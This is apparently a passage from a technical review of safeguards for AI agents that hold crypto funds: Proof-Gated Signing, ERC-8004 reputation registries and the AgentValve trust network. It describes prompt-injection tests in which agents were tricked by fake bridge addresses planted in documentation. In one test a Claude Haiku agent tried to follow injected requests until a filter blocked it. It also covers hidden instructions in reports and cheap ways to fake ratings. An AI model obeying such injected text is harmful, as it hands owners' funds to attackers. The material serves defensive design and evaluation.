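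The PGS paper does not measure how often real transactions drift, which would be the most useful thing to know. The closest evidence comes from *EVM Workloads in the Wild* (2026), which re-executed real transactions from Ethereum and Base on earlier states of the chain and compared how much computation they needed. Trades and other DeFi transactions, combined with transactions by bots that profit from transaction order, made up the largest share of the transactions whose computation changed. DeFi transactions thus often depend on recent state, but a change in computation is not a financial loss, so PGS's practical benefit remains unknown.

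The checks added a median of about 41,000 gas, roughly twice what an ordinary transfer uses. With ether at $2,500, that costs between $0.10 and $3.08, depending on how busy Ethereum is. A treasury could easily afford that for a $10,000 swap, but perhaps not for a payment of a few cents. The guard took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds to decide on a local machine and would take longer over a network.

### What a clean simulation did to a reviewing model

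The author also gave 120 of the scenarios, half of them harmful, to a reviewing model from Anthropic's Claude family, which judged whether each transaction matched the agent's task. The model saw only the proposed calls in one run and also saw the simulation's result in the other. It stopped 35 of the 60 attacks in each run, while PGS stopped 56.

The equal totals conceal large differences between kinds of attack. Each row in this table covers five scenarios:

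| Attack | Stopped by the model alone | Stopped by the model with a simulation | Stopped by PGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake exchange pool | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Sandwich attack | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Contract upgrade after the check | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Fee increase after the check | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Fake bridge | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Slow losses within the policy | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The simulation exposed the fake pools because it showed the wallet receiving too little. But it also led the model to approve all five contract upgrades, compared with two without it. The simulation ran before the upgrade, so it could not contain any information about the new code. It showed an ordinary trade, which the model apparently took as evidence that the contract was safe.

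This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The difference is three scenarios, and if the five cases were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in six. The tests used only Claude models and one set of instructions, with about 48 transactions shown at a time. A developer who passes simulation results to a reviewing model, as *ChainClaw*'s pipeline does in condensed form, should still test whether those results make the model overconfident.

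The reviewing model was sometimes better than PGS at detecting risk in advance. Without the simulation, it refused the swap in all five sandwich scenarios before any attack had taken place, because the minimum output was zero. It also refused all five harmless swaps with a minimum of zero, which is defensible because the agent could set a sensible minimum and try again. But it was inconsistent, approving the swaps in the fee-increase scenarios even though the deceived agent had also set the minimum to zero. The author regards the two methods as complementary. A model can question whether the agent should trade with a suspicious contract at all, whereas post-conditions limit the damage if the model approves the trade.

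#### Agents that proposed their own transactions

In a smaller test, Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku each operated a wallet in ten tasks, six of which contained prompt injections. Both models ignored a forged invoice and a fake exchange pool. Opus also declined a malicious token giveaway and a request to transfer ownership. Haiku reported that it had tried to comply with both, but a safety filter in its software blocked the calls.

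An attacker tricked both models with a fake bridge by putting its address into the documentation that the agents read. A bridge is a service that moves tokens to another blockchain. PGS refused the deposits because value left the wallet and nothing came back. It would refuse a deposit to a genuine bridge for the same reason, unless the owner had listed that bridge. For bridges, PGS therefore protects the wallet only as well as the owner's list does. The test had 20 episodes, and the agents knew that they were on a test network, so the results are weak evidence of how often such attacks would succeed in practice.

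### Losses within the policy

All nine attacks that succeeded against PGS belonged to one family, in which the attacker had the agent make a series of swaps that each lost about 1.8 per cent, within the 3 per cent limit. No check of a single transaction could refuse these swaps without also refusing legitimate swaps that lose as much. The session budget of $5,000 stopped the series after the attacker had gained between $4,530 and $4,760. Without a guard, the attacker gained between $5,700 and $10,800.

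The saving looks modest because the scripted attacks were short. Without a budget, a patient attacker could continue until the wallet was empty. The budget also limits losses on large trades. Three per cent of a $1 million swap is $30,000, so the $5,000 budget is the tighter limit for any trade above about $166,000. But the budget covers only one session, so an owner who automatically starts a new session every morning exposes another $5,000 to an attacker each day.

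Honest trading also uses up the budget, because fees and price movements caused by the wallet's own trades count as losses. About a hundred swaps like the one above, at $50 each, would exhaust it. The author simulated five sessions of 40 random honest transactions, and in three of them the budget ran out after 23 to 31 transactions. Of the 200 transactions, 183 went through. When the exchanges' prices could drift from the oracle's, the number fell to 155. The author suggests increasing the budget with trading volume, which would help a busy agent but would also let an attacker raise the budget by trading more. The author also suggests measuring losses against the normal cost of a trade, which seems safer.

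The three benign scenarios that PGS refused show a similar conflict. They were swaps of $100,000 to $117,000 on an exchange with little liquidity, and they actually cost between 2.2 and 2.6 per cent. PGS refused them because the guard had to allow for errors in the oracle's prices, which pushed the possible loss above 3 per cent. An owner can raise s to permit such trades, but an attacker could then take more in each one.

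*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how two concurrent requests can each pass a budget check but together exceed the budget, because both checks read the same earlier total. Suppose the wallet has lost $4,700 of the $5,000 it is allowed to lose, and the agent proposes two swaps at once that could each lose $249. Either swap alone could bring the total loss to $4,949, but both together could bring it to $5,198. The guard therefore has to finish one transaction before it checks the next, or reserve the possible loss when it approves each one.

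A policy can also be wrong. If an owner sets s to 30 per cent by mistake, the proof is still valid, but the wallet can lose ten times as much on each trade, up to the session budget. The post-conditions also don't cover assets that the guard doesn't track. PGS rejects transactions that visibly involve such assets, so it is a poor fit for an agent that trades new or obscure tokens.

Off-chain signatures need a separate control. Some tokens accept a permit, a signed message that lets its holder take tokens later. An agent that signs a permit sends no transaction from the wallet, so the post-conditions have nothing to check.

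### Post-conditions in existing wallets

PGS has not protected real money, but simpler post-conditions have. The Phantom wallet uses a program called Lighthouse to add them to some of its users' transactions on the Solana blockchain. According to Berger's *Phantom enhances anti-spoofing transaction security using Lighthouse Protocol*, these checks cancel a transaction if its result differs materially from the preview the user saw. Phantom warns developers that the checks can also stop transactions that would otherwise succeed.

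Phantom's method relies on a person to reject a bad trade after seeing its preview. An autonomous agent has no one to do this, so PGS adds a policy defining which results are acceptable. PGS also calculates new limits for each transaction, whereas the owner fixes the balance restrictions in MetaMask's *Caveats reference* when granting authority.

A check that compares balances before and after a transaction can pass when it should fail. Consensys Diligence's audit *MetaMask Delegation Framework* (2024) warned that a contract called during the transaction may start a second operation that changes the same balance. Suppose someone already owes the treasury 4 WETH. A dishonest exchange could trigger that payment during a swap and deliver nothing itself, and the treasury's balance would still rise by enough to pass. PGS also compares balances, so its users would need to rule this out.

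Forshtat and colleagues propose a change to Ethereum that would let a final check read every balance and stored value that a transaction had changed and every event it had emitted. A wallet could then detect a standard token leaving even if the token was not on the wallet's list. The proposal is still a draft and depends on another change to Ethereum. Even a complete check would apply only to the transaction that carries it, so old token approvals would remain usable in other transactions. An owner who installs such a guard should first revoke those approvals, as the ENS DAO did.

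## ERC-8004 and public ratings of AI agents

Proof-Gated Signing checks an agent's transactions regardless of whose agent it is. ERC-8004, another proposed Ethereum standard, provides a public record that owners of funds can use to choose among agents they don't know. Anyone can register an AI agent on a blockchain, and its customers can rate it there. Smart contracts can read the ratings, so a DeFi protocol could in principle let well-rated agents manage more money.

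ERC-8004 ratings are not yet good evidence that an agent can be trusted with real capital, although Mantle (2026), a blockchain network that adopted the standard in February 2026, promised that the standard would give agents the "credentials" they need to manage it. By May 2026, most ratings came from wallets that shared a source of funds with other reviewers. Hardly any came with evidence that the reviewer had used the agent, and a false rating on Base cost a fraction of a cent.

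De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis published the first draft of *ERC-8004* in August 2025. People from the Ethereum Foundation, MetaMask, Coinbase and Google wrote the standard, according to Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents*. Two of its three registries have run on Ethereum since 29 January 2026, but a developer in the forum thread *ERC-8004* still called the standard a draft in mid-2026.

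### What the three registries store

The standard provides for one copy of each registry on every blockchain that adopts it.

| Registry | What it stores | Who may write to it | What another contract can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's number and owner, a link to its registration file, its payment wallet | Anyone can register an agent; the owner or an appointed helper can update the entry | All of these |
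| Reputation | A number, its decimal places, two labels called tags, and whether the reviewer has withdrawn the rating | Any address except the agent's owner and appointed helpers | Single ratings, or the average for chosen reviewers and tags |
| Validation | A request to check a piece of work, the checker's address, and a result from 0 to 100 | The owner or a helper makes the request; the named checker answers | Single results, or the average for chosen checkers |

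An agent's identity is an NFT, a unique token that its owner can transfer or sell. The registration file describes the agent and lists the addresses of its services. This file is usually stored outside the registry. If it is on a web server, a contract can read the link but not the file.

The same problem affects the evidence for a rating. A reviewer can attach a link to a file with proof of payment, but the reputation registry writes this link only to the transaction's log, which contracts cannot read. A contract that relies on a rating can therefore read the number but not the evidence for it.

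The validation registry's launch on the main networks is pending, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026). Developers have tried it on a test network.

### From registration to the first rating

Suppose a company has built an agent that compares exchange prices for DAO treasuries.

1. The company calls the identity registry, which creates a token with the agent's number and gives it to the company.
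2. The company publishes a registration file and stores the link in the registry.
3. A DAO's software finds the agent, reads the file and orders a price comparison. It pays 50 cents in USDC through x402, a protocol with which programs pay for web services.
4. The agent delivers the comparison. The DAO's wallet sends the reputation registry a rating of 90 with the tag "quality".
5. The registry checks that this wallet is not the agent's owner or an appointed helper, and stores the rating.
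6. Another protocol's contract asks for the agent's average "quality" rating from a list of reviewers that includes the DAO. The answer is 90.

The registry would have accepted the same rating from a wallet that had never paid or used the agent.

An earlier revision of Ethereum's *ERC 8004* required the agent to sign an authorisation for each reviewer and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The deployed contracts have neither rule. Requiring authorisation would have prevented strangers from ruining an agent's score, but a company could still have authorised its own wallets to praise its agent and refused to authorise dissatisfied customers.

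### Registrations without working agents

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating up to 13 May 2026 on Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain, a cheaper network that runs the same kind of contracts. They found 173,473 registrations.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| With a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
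| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings without evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Median fee for one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The latest count is 2,358,039 registrations across Ethereum-compatible networks, published around 1 December 2026 by ASPERN, a company that sells data on automated finance. ASPERN's *independent evidence and risk intelligence for autonomous capital* gave 941,317 on 21 October. The company relabelled the figure between these dates, so part of the increase may come from a different way of counting.

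Few of these entries represent an agent that someone could hire. Based on the percentages in the table, only about 12,000 registrations have a valid file and a declared service. Xiong and colleagues call these services live in their summary, but they checked only whether each file listed a service. ASPERN contacted 2,088 servers listed for agents on 30 November, and 613 responded. Only 279 sent a normal success code. That count is probably a little too low, because a paid service may correctly respond with a request for payment.

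The number of registrations is a poor measure of how many agents are at work, because many entries came from mass registration. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created almost half of the agents. The same one-sentence description, advertising an AI trading agent with an on-chain reputation, appears on 49,187 agents, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain. Mass registration is not necessarily fraud. A company may reserve an identity before its agent is ready, and some platforms register agents for their users. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

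### Four requirements for a useful rating

Xiong and colleagues argue that a rating must meet four conditions before a contract relies on it. The numbers must use comparable scales, a few false entries must not change the result much, each entry must come from a real interaction, and manipulation must cost more than it earns. They conclude that the reputation registry meets none of these conditions.

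#### Comparable scales

The contract accepts almost any number as a rating, and reviewers freely choose the tags that explain what it means. On Base, 764 ratings were above 100, and 730 of these recorded revenue. If one reviewer reports revenue of $1,600 and another gives the agent 90 out of 100 for quality, the average of 845 is meaningless.

A contract can avoid this by filtering for a single tag, but reviewers also use the same tag differently. On Ethereum, ratings tagged "review" had a median of 4 and a maximum of 100, apparently because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100. An agent with one top mark on each scale would average 52.5. Tags also don't indicate whether a high number is good or, as with response times, bad.

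#### Resistance to false entries

The registry's summary function returns a mean. Suppose an agent has 20 honest ratings that average 85, and a protocol trusts agents with at least 90. The agent's owner uses another wallet to add ten ratings of 100:

(20 × 85 + 10 × 100) / 30 = 90.

At the study's median fee on Base, this costs about 3 cents. In general, the owner needs

k = n(τ − m) / (100 − τ)

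ratings of 100, rounded up, where n is the number of existing ratings, m their mean and τ the target. An agent with 200 honest ratings would need 100 false ones, for 27 cents. A long record therefore makes the attack dearer, but hardly prevents it.

The deployed contract accepts values up to 10³⁸, so the owner can raise the mean to 90 with a single rating of 190 instead of ten ratings. A rival can likewise lower a score with one large negative rating. The agent with the most ratings in the study had 1,552, with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that mean to zero.

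Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median, the middle value when the ratings are in order, or a mean that leaves out the extremes. Suppose the 20 honest ratings are the whole numbers from 75 to 95, without 85. Their median is 85, and adding a single rating of 190, or of a million, raises it only to 86.

Ten ratings of 100, however, move the median to 90.5, slightly further than they move the mean. Twenty-one false ratings cost about 6 cents on Base and give the attacker a majority, which raises the median to 100. If all the honest reviewers had given 85, ten false ratings would have had no effect, so the protection depends on how closely honest reviewers agree. A median protects against a single absurd rating, but a protocol also has to limit how many ratings one party can submit. On Base, one reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

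For most agents, the choice between mean and median makes little difference because whoever controls a single reviewer's wallet determines the score. In ASPERN's December data, 217,859 of the 236,802 rated agents have exactly one reviewer.

#### A link to real transactions

A reviewer can support a rating with proof of payment or a reference to a task, but at least 98.7 per cent of the ratings on each chain had neither. The registry does not check stated proofs, so they are weak evidence. On Base, reviewers flagged as coordinated gave 92.6 per cent of the ratings with a payment proof and the same share of the ratings without any evidence.

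Xiong and colleagues checked whether reviewers had paid without mentioning it by looking for USDC transfers of the kind x402 uses. Only 6.2 per cent of reviewers on Base had ever sent such a transfer to anyone, and those reviewers wrote 5.1 per cent of the ratings.

The other reviewers may still have been customers. Some services are free, some customers pay in other ways, and a company may pay from one address and review from another. In the forum thread, a developer describes businesses whose payments are signed by a custodian, which holds their keys. But a contract cannot distinguish these customers from impostors, so it should not treat the missing evidence of payment as harmless.

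#### Cost and gain

Xiong and colleagues compare the cost of a false rating with the payments that agents on Base had received. Agents with at least one traceable payment had received a median total of $0.70, which is 259 times the median fee for a rating.

This comparison is only a rough guide, because an attacker's gain depends on what a high score unlocks, not on the agent's past revenue. If a contract releases 10,000 USDC to any agent with a score of 90, the attack in the example above earns 10,000 USDC for 3 cents. The low median also suggests that few people have yet trusted these agents with much money. Xiong and colleagues do not measure whether anyone lost money because of a false rating.

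### Reviewers with a common source of funds

The ban on rating one's own agent applies to addresses, and one person can create any number of them. To look for such Sybil identities, Xiong and colleagues traced the first funds each reviewer's address received. A new address cannot pay transaction fees until someone sends it ether, or BNB on BNB Smart Chain. They identified this first sender, then that sender's own first sender, and so on back to the start. They then grouped reviewers whose trails led to the same address.

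Suppose wallet A sends wallet B its first ether, and B sends wallet C its first ether. If B and C both review agents, the test flags both. It also connects B and C if A funded B on Base and C on Ethereum.

The test can flag honest people. Newcomers often buy ether at an exchange, which sends it to them from a wallet it uses for many customers. Those who received their first ether from that wallet all have the same first funder, even if they are strangers. Xiong and colleagues exclude funders that are smart contracts, but they do not mention excluding exchange wallets, which are often ordinary accounts. An app that sends each new user a little ether for fees could also make strangers look connected. The percentages in the table therefore show how many reviewers share a source of funds, and the share of fake reviewers may be lower.

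The test can also miss fake reviewers, since an attacker can fund wallets from several exchanges or through a contract. In one case on Base, someone used a contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 never made another transaction. The researchers found this group by tracing who had called the contract, which the test does not do.

The ratings are better evidence of coordination than the funding trails alone. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of that chain's total, and 73 per cent of their scores were exactly 70. That chain's ratings would mainly reflect this group even if every other flagged reviewer were honest.

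Such a group may not be meant to inflate scores. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered an agent's score by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by a median of 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain. A company that monitors agents might, for example, automatically post results from many wallets. But if one owner controls 20 wallets, a mean counts that owner's opinion 20 times.

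When Xiong and colleagues removed all flagged ratings, 15.8 per cent of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8 per cent on Base had no ratings left. Ethereum had the lowest share, but flagged ratings were more common among the agents there that customers are most likely to hire. Of the rated Ethereum agents with a valid file and a declared service, 81 per cent had flagged ratings, compared with 26 per cent of all rated agents.

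Two simpler counts, which do not use funding trails, also show that a few reviewers wrote a large share of the ratings. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) found that one address had written 65.8 per cent of the 980 ratings for the first 10,000 agents. Ten addresses wrote 34 per cent of the 911,582 ratings in ASPERN's collection.

### The designers' answer

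The designers did not intend the raw average as a sign of trust. The specification warns that unfiltered results are open to Sybil attacks, and the deployed summary function requires the caller to name the reviewers whose ratings to include. The designers expected other developers to build services that assess reviewers and calculate more sophisticated scores off the blockchain.

Filtering ratings by reviewer works well for a caller that already knows whom to trust. If a treasury asks only for ratings from three security firms, a thousand fake reviewers have no effect, and an attacker would have to deceive or bribe a firm or steal its key. But the treasury's trust comes from what it knows about the firms, and the registry only publishes their opinions in a form that a contract can read. Most agents will also have no rating from any of the three.

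Xiong and colleagues reply that the other defences are missing or too weak. No established system yet assesses the reviewers, tags have no common meaning, and a service that calculates scores off-chain starts from the same unproven ratings. One such service they mention, Helixa, computes its own score from 0 to 100 for agents on Base, but the score helps only contracts that use Helixa.

Xiong and colleagues have the better argument about what the standard should offer by default. A developer without a list of trusted reviewers can get the full list of an agent's raters from the registry and pass it to the summary function, in which case the requirement to name reviewers provides no protection.

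### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues discussed their findings with the standard's designers and proposed changes for its next version. They have not built or tested these changes. Each would help, but most would still leave the attacker another method.

| Problem | Recommended change | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Registrations without agents | One standard test of whether an agent is live | A live agent can still be incompetent |
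| Incomparable numbers | A list of tags with units, permitted ranges and directions, and one tag for overall quality | Some reviewers are stricter than others |
| A few entries move the score | A median or trimmed mean, and a cap on each reviewer's influence | A new wallet counts as a new reviewer |
| No evidence of a transaction | A required payment or task reference, or separate totals for ratings with and without one | Owners can pay their own agents |
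| Cheap manipulation | A deposit that dishonest reviewers lose, or more weight for larger payments | Honest reviewers may not want to risk a deposit |
| Many wallets with one owner | A cap on the influence of each funder or verified person | Unrelated customers of an exchange may share a funder |

Payment evidence would make casual fraud more expensive, but owners who pay their own agents lose only the fees. An owner could put $1,000 in a second wallet, use it to hire their own agent, and give the agent a rating of 100. The payment would be real, and sending the same $1,000 round ten times would create a record of $10,000 in business.

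In the forum thread, the developer of AgentBond, a system in which agents deposit money and forfeit it if they fail, claims that its scores are impossible to fake because they come from on-chain transactions. But the example shows that an owner can invent business on-chain. A fee that the owner cannot recover would deter this better. If the payment system kept 5 per cent, inventing the same $10,000 of business would cost $500.

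Another developer in the thread addresses the problem of scales in his wallet project, CardZero, which runs its own version of the registries and attaches the hash of a published set of scoring rules to every rating. A contract can then select ratings that follow the same rules, so the numbers are comparable without a central list of tags. This doesn't prevent fake reviews, because a fake reviewer can cite the same rules.

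### Changed models and sold identities

Even an honest rating describes an agent's past behavior. Early in the forum thread *ERC-8004*, an AI developer objected that an agent's registered identity does not include the language model behind it. An owner can earn good ratings with an expensive model, then switch to a cheap one and keep the score. Recording the model's name would solve only part of the problem, because DX Terminal Pro's tests showed that the prompt also affects how an agent behaves.

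If an agent has 200 ratings of 95 and its customers rate it 60 after such a switch, its mean rating stays at or above 90 until the 34th bad rating. Its median would still be 95 after 199 bad ratings, because a median that resists false ratings is also slow to reflect a real decline. The protocol could count only recent ratings, but then an attacker would need fewer false ones to change the score.

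An owner can also sell the identity itself. The registry deletes the payment wallet when the token changes hands, but the ratings remain. Another participant in the thread objected that an agent may not perform the same for its buyer. A thief could also buy a well-rated identity just to use its reputation once.

Liu recorded transfers of 1,816 of the first 10,000 agents in roughly the first two weeks, so changes of ownership are common enough for a protocol to check. The transfers are not evidence of a market in reputations, because many may have been platforms handing identities to their users.

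A protocol could save the owner's address and a hash of the registration file when it approves an agent, and suspend the approval if either changes. This would detect an ordinary sale of the identity, but not a sale in which the seller hands over the private key of the wallet that owns it, or a change of model on the same server.

### What validation could add

When the AI developer raised the problem of changing models, another participant replied that the validation registry could verify which model an agent had used, and that reputation was enough where the model did not matter. A checker could repeat the work and lose a deposit if it reported a false result. The agent could instead supply a cryptographic proof or run in isolated hardware that certifies which program produced the answer.

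This evidence would be much stronger than a stranger's rating, but narrower in scope. A checker can confirm that a stated model produced a recommendation to sell ether from the data it received, but a bad recommendation based on a false price in that data would still pass.

The agent's owner also chooses the checker, and could choose a friend. A contract that uses the results therefore needs rules for which checkers to accept, just as it does for reviewers. ERC-8004 leaves the checkers' incentives, including any penalties for false results, to the systems that do the checking.

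Checking results may also take too long for trading. AgentChain, whose developer tested a connection to the validation registry, gives others at least 24 hours to challenge a result. That delay is reasonable before a client pays for a report, but seldom for a swap.

### What a protocol can use a rating for

Ratings are useful when a wrong decision would cost little. A treasury can use ratings, preferably from reviewers it has chosen, to shortlist agents and then give each one a small trial. If it tries ten agents with a total budget of $100 each, it can lose at most $1,000, even if every rating is false. A dishonest agent may behave well until it gets more money, so each time the treasury raises the limit, it must be able to afford to lose the new amount.

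A high score should not unlock funds by itself, even if all the reviewers are honest. Customers may have rated the agent for its market reports, and those ratings are weak evidence of how it would manage a treasury. More fundamentally, a delegation check has to establish that the owner granted the authority. Ratings come from other people, so a contract that releases funds based on a public score lets strangers decide who can use the owner's money.

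One developer in the forum thread reached the same conclusion while building OmniClaw, a payment system for agents. OmniClaw uses ERC-8004 to look up an agent's identity and reputation, but a separate program that the agent cannot bypass decides whether the agent may spend. An ERC-8126 wallet score cannot replace that decision either, because it measures risks in the agent's wallet and website. A protocol that still wants ratings to influence payments needs to set a firm limit on how much money ratings can release, as AgentValve does.

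Protocols should be equally careful about automatic penalties. If a low public score suspended an agent, a rival on Base could trigger the suspension for a fraction of a cent, perhaps when the agent needed to add collateral to a loan. A bad rating from an unknown reviewer is a reason to check the agent's transactions. A protocol can reasonably suspend new trades after a warning from a reviewer it has chosen, as long as the agent can still repay debt and return money to its owner.

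## AgentValve, a payment limit for markets with fake ratings

A buyer cannot tell from a score of 90 how much money is safe to risk, even if every rating is honest, and Xiong and colleagues found that false ratings are cheap on ERC-8004. In *AgentValve*, Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) replace the public score with limited amounts of trust between particular parties, so an AI agent can pay a provider only as much as existing trust links support. They designed the system for agents that buy services and tested a prototype on a local test blockchain. A DeFi protocol would need to change it substantially before using it to hand over trading rights.

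### How one payment works

A link from one agent to another has a capacity, which is the amount the first agent is willing to risk on the second. The capacity is like a credit line, except that nobody lends or deposits money. Links run in one direction, so the second agent does not have to trust the first.

Suppose agent E tries to buy a market report from agent C for 5 USDC. E has never dealt with C, but E has a link of capacity 10 to agent B, and B has a link of capacity 8 to C.

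1. E's software asks a pathfinder, a program that reads the public record of links, for a route to C. The pathfinder returns E → B → C.
2. E submits this route to AgentValve's contract, which checks that both links exist and have at least 5 units free. A wrong or outdated route fails this check, so E doesn't have to trust the pathfinder.
3. In the same transaction, the contract sends 5 USDC directly from E to C and reserves 5 units on each link. Other payments can now use only 5 units from E to B and 3 from B to C.
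4. C delivers the report, and E gives feedback.

| E's feedback | Capacity E → B | Capacity B → C | New link E → C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Neutral, or none before the deadline | 10 | 8 | None |
| Bad | 5 | 3 | None |

After good feedback, E can pay C up to 5 USDC again without B. Bad feedback permanently uses up the reserved capacity, but it doesn't return E's money.

The reservation also prevents two payments from relying on the same trust. If two buyers each try to pay C 6 USDC through B at the same moment, the contract accepts one payment, which leaves only 2 of B's 8 units, so it rejects the other.

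The first links come from TrustRoots, parties that the system's founders choose and assume to be honest. A new provider can buy a link from a TrustRoot by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the link's capacity, if the TrustRoot's budget allows it. A new buyer can make a first payment through a TrustRoot without any links.

### Why extra identities don't help an attacker

Suppose two links, each with a capacity of 10 USDC, lead from honest agents to an attacker. The attacker creates four more identities and gives the links among them a capacity of 1,000 USDC. Any payment from an honest agent to one of these identities still has to cross one of the two original links, so at most 20 USDC is exposed, even if the attacker creates ten thousand identities. If honest agents have already paid 12 USDC to one identity, only 8 USDC remains for all the others together.

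In general,

F ≤ C,

where C is the total capacity of the links from honest agents to the attacker. F is the most that honest agents can lose at that moment, counting payments that still await feedback and any further payments the contract would accept. The idea comes from Bazaar, an earlier design for limiting fraud in online marketplaces.

The limit of 20 applies only at a given moment, so an attacker's total fraud can exceed it. If the honest agents report every fraud in time and create no new links, the attacker's capacity runs out after 20 USDC of fraud. But an attacker who first sells 100 USDC of satisfactory services can gain another 100 units of capacity and then cheat buyers out of up to 120 USDC.

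Slow discovery is a bigger weakness. Suppose the attacker sells 20 USDC of false market data, and the buyers notice the errors only after the feedback deadline. By then, the contract has treated their silence as neutral and restored both links, so the attacker can repeat the sale. Five rounds would cost the buyers 100 USDC without exceeding the limit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this. A later deadline would give buyers more time, but it would tie up capacity that honest sellers need.

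### False complaints from a buyer

An attacker can also pose as a buyer, pay through honest agents and then falsely give bad feedback. This destroys trust capacity that honest agents need to trade with each other. AgentValve limits the loss to H − 1 units of capacity for each unit the attacker pays honest agents, where H is the maximum number of links allowed in a route.

In an example with H = 6, the attacker first needs a link into the honest part of the network, which it can get only by paying an honest provider and giving good feedback. It pays 10 USDC and receives a link of capacity 10. It then sends another 10 USDC along a route that starts with this link and continues over five links between honest agents. After a false complaint, each of those five links loses 10 units, for a total of 50. The attack also uses up the attacker's own link, so the attacker has to pay an honest provider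 again before repeating it.

The attacker has actually paid 20 USDC here, so it destroyed 2.5 units for each unit paid. It could destroy more per unit paid by sending the second payment to an accomplice. The route would then include only four links between honest agents, but the attacker would keep the second 10 USDC and destroy 40 units for the 10 it paid. Zhang and colleagues give the same tighter limit, H − 2 for routes of three or more links, but keep H − 1 for simplicity.

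The attacker's real cost may be much lower than the amount paid, because the provider may deliver something useful or give a refund. A buyer can also obstruct others without complaining, simply by giving no feedback. The capacity then stays reserved until the deadline, after which the buyer can reserve it again. Limits on the length and number of routes reduce this problem but do not solve it.

### What is proved and what is simulated

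Zhang and colleagues prove that both limits hold, that the contract accepts only routes with enough free capacity, and that every reservation can eventually end. These proofs cover the protocol's rules under stated assumptions, so a bug in the contract's code could still break the limits.

The simulations used artificial networks and one built from Ethereum data from 29 January to 2 August 2026. To build that one, the researchers took payments between owners of agents registered under ERC-8004 and treated every payer as satisfied. The 12,527 payments formed 1,628 links among 1,055 owners. Treating every payment as a sign of trust is optimistic, since some payers may have been cheated and some may have been paying another address of their own.

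In the main test, the researchers added up to 10,000 Sybil identities behind existing links. Exposure stayed at the links' capacity, while two rating-based systems allowed 10,000 times as much. This confirms that the prototype follows the rule, but the comparison was uneven because neither rating system had an overall cap.

The false-complaint test on the Ethereum network used five owners with high-capacity links as attackers. With routes of up to eight links, they destroyed an average of 3.6 units per unit paid, about half the permitted maximum of 7 (H − 1), because low-capacity links limited the payments. In an artificial network, attackers reached exactly H − 1. This result is hard to reconcile with the tighter limit in the paper's discussion, so the test seems to count costs or damage differently.

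#### Many honest payments would fail

The Ethereum data also shows that a limit based on trust would often block payments. Only 1.8 per cent of possible payer–recipient pairs had any route between them. Of 100 test payments between connected pairs, each worth at most about $12, only half succeeded, even with up to eight routes of ten links each, mostly because the links were too small. Removing the single most central link disconnected almost 12 per cent of the connected pairs, so a well-aimed false complaint could do more damage than the H − 1 limit suggests.

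All 100 payments succeeded in an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six links each. AgentValve may therefore work well in a large, well-connected market. No such market exists yet, and a system that refuses most payments may not attract enough users to create one.

#### What a payment costs

A payment over one direct link reportedly costs $0.04 to $0.21, assuming an ether price of $2,498 and low Ethereum fees. This excludes the later feedback, which adds roughly $0.015 to $0.075 if it is good. Zhang and colleagues call direct-link payments common because 87 per cent of the payments in their data repeated an earlier one between the same two owners.

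Buyers most need AgentValve when they pay strangers, and those payments usually require a longer route. At the same prices, running the contract over eight links costs $0.11 to $0.56, which is acceptable for a $100 purchase but could exceed the price of a 50-cent report.

### Trusted founders, prompt buyers and one currency

The exposure limit depends on the TrustRoots being honest. A dishonest TrustRoot could pay an accomplice, give good feedback, get the money back privately and repeat this to build a link of any size. New buyers could then make their first payments to the accomplice through that link, even though no honest agent had ever trusted the accomplice. Anyone may join AgentValve, but its users still have to trust whoever chose the TrustRoots.

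The proofs also assume that honest clients resolve their payments before the deadline. An AI agent can respond quickly, but it may not recognise bad work. In its report, a provider could even hide an instruction for the buyer's agent to give good feedback. The agent would then increase the capacity of a provider that had cheated it, and the contract could not detect the problem.

AgentValve measures all payments and links in one currency. If that currency is a stablecoin, the contract needs no oracle and can calculate exactly how much each payment puts at risk.

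### What a DeFi protocol would have to change

A treasury that pays for a report can lose at most the price. When it lets an agent trade, the money stays in the treasury's account, and the possible loss depends on every trade the agent makes. The contract would then have to reserve capacity for the largest possible loss instead of for a payment. Proof-Gated Signing's session budget could provide that figure if the treasury's account enforced the budget.

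For a $5,000 budget, AgentValve would reserve $5,000 of capacity between the treasury and the agent when the treasury issued a session key. The reservation would have to last until the key had expired and the agent's positions were closed. But under the present rules, a missed feedback deadline would release the capacity while the agent could still trade. The contract would also need an oracle to add up losses in different tokens.

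Feedback would need new rules too. An agent may lose $2,000 only because ether fell, or make $2,000 by taking risks the treasury had forbidden, so the treasury would have to judge whether the agent followed its mandate. The contract would also need a way to use up only part of a reservation. Positive feedback should increase trust more slowly. If each successful session added its full $5,000 to the link, ten sessions would let the agent put another $50,000 at risk.

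Like a good rating, other agents' trust could not replace the treasury's own permission or its account's checks on each trade.

A treasury that uses one agent it knows would gain little from AgentValve, since a budget in its own account already limits the loss. AgentValve could help when many treasuries hire agents they don't know. If 50 treasuries each risk $5,000 on agents that secretly belong to one operator, their separate budgets allow a combined loss of $250,000. A shared trust network could limit that total.

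### Insurance and bonds

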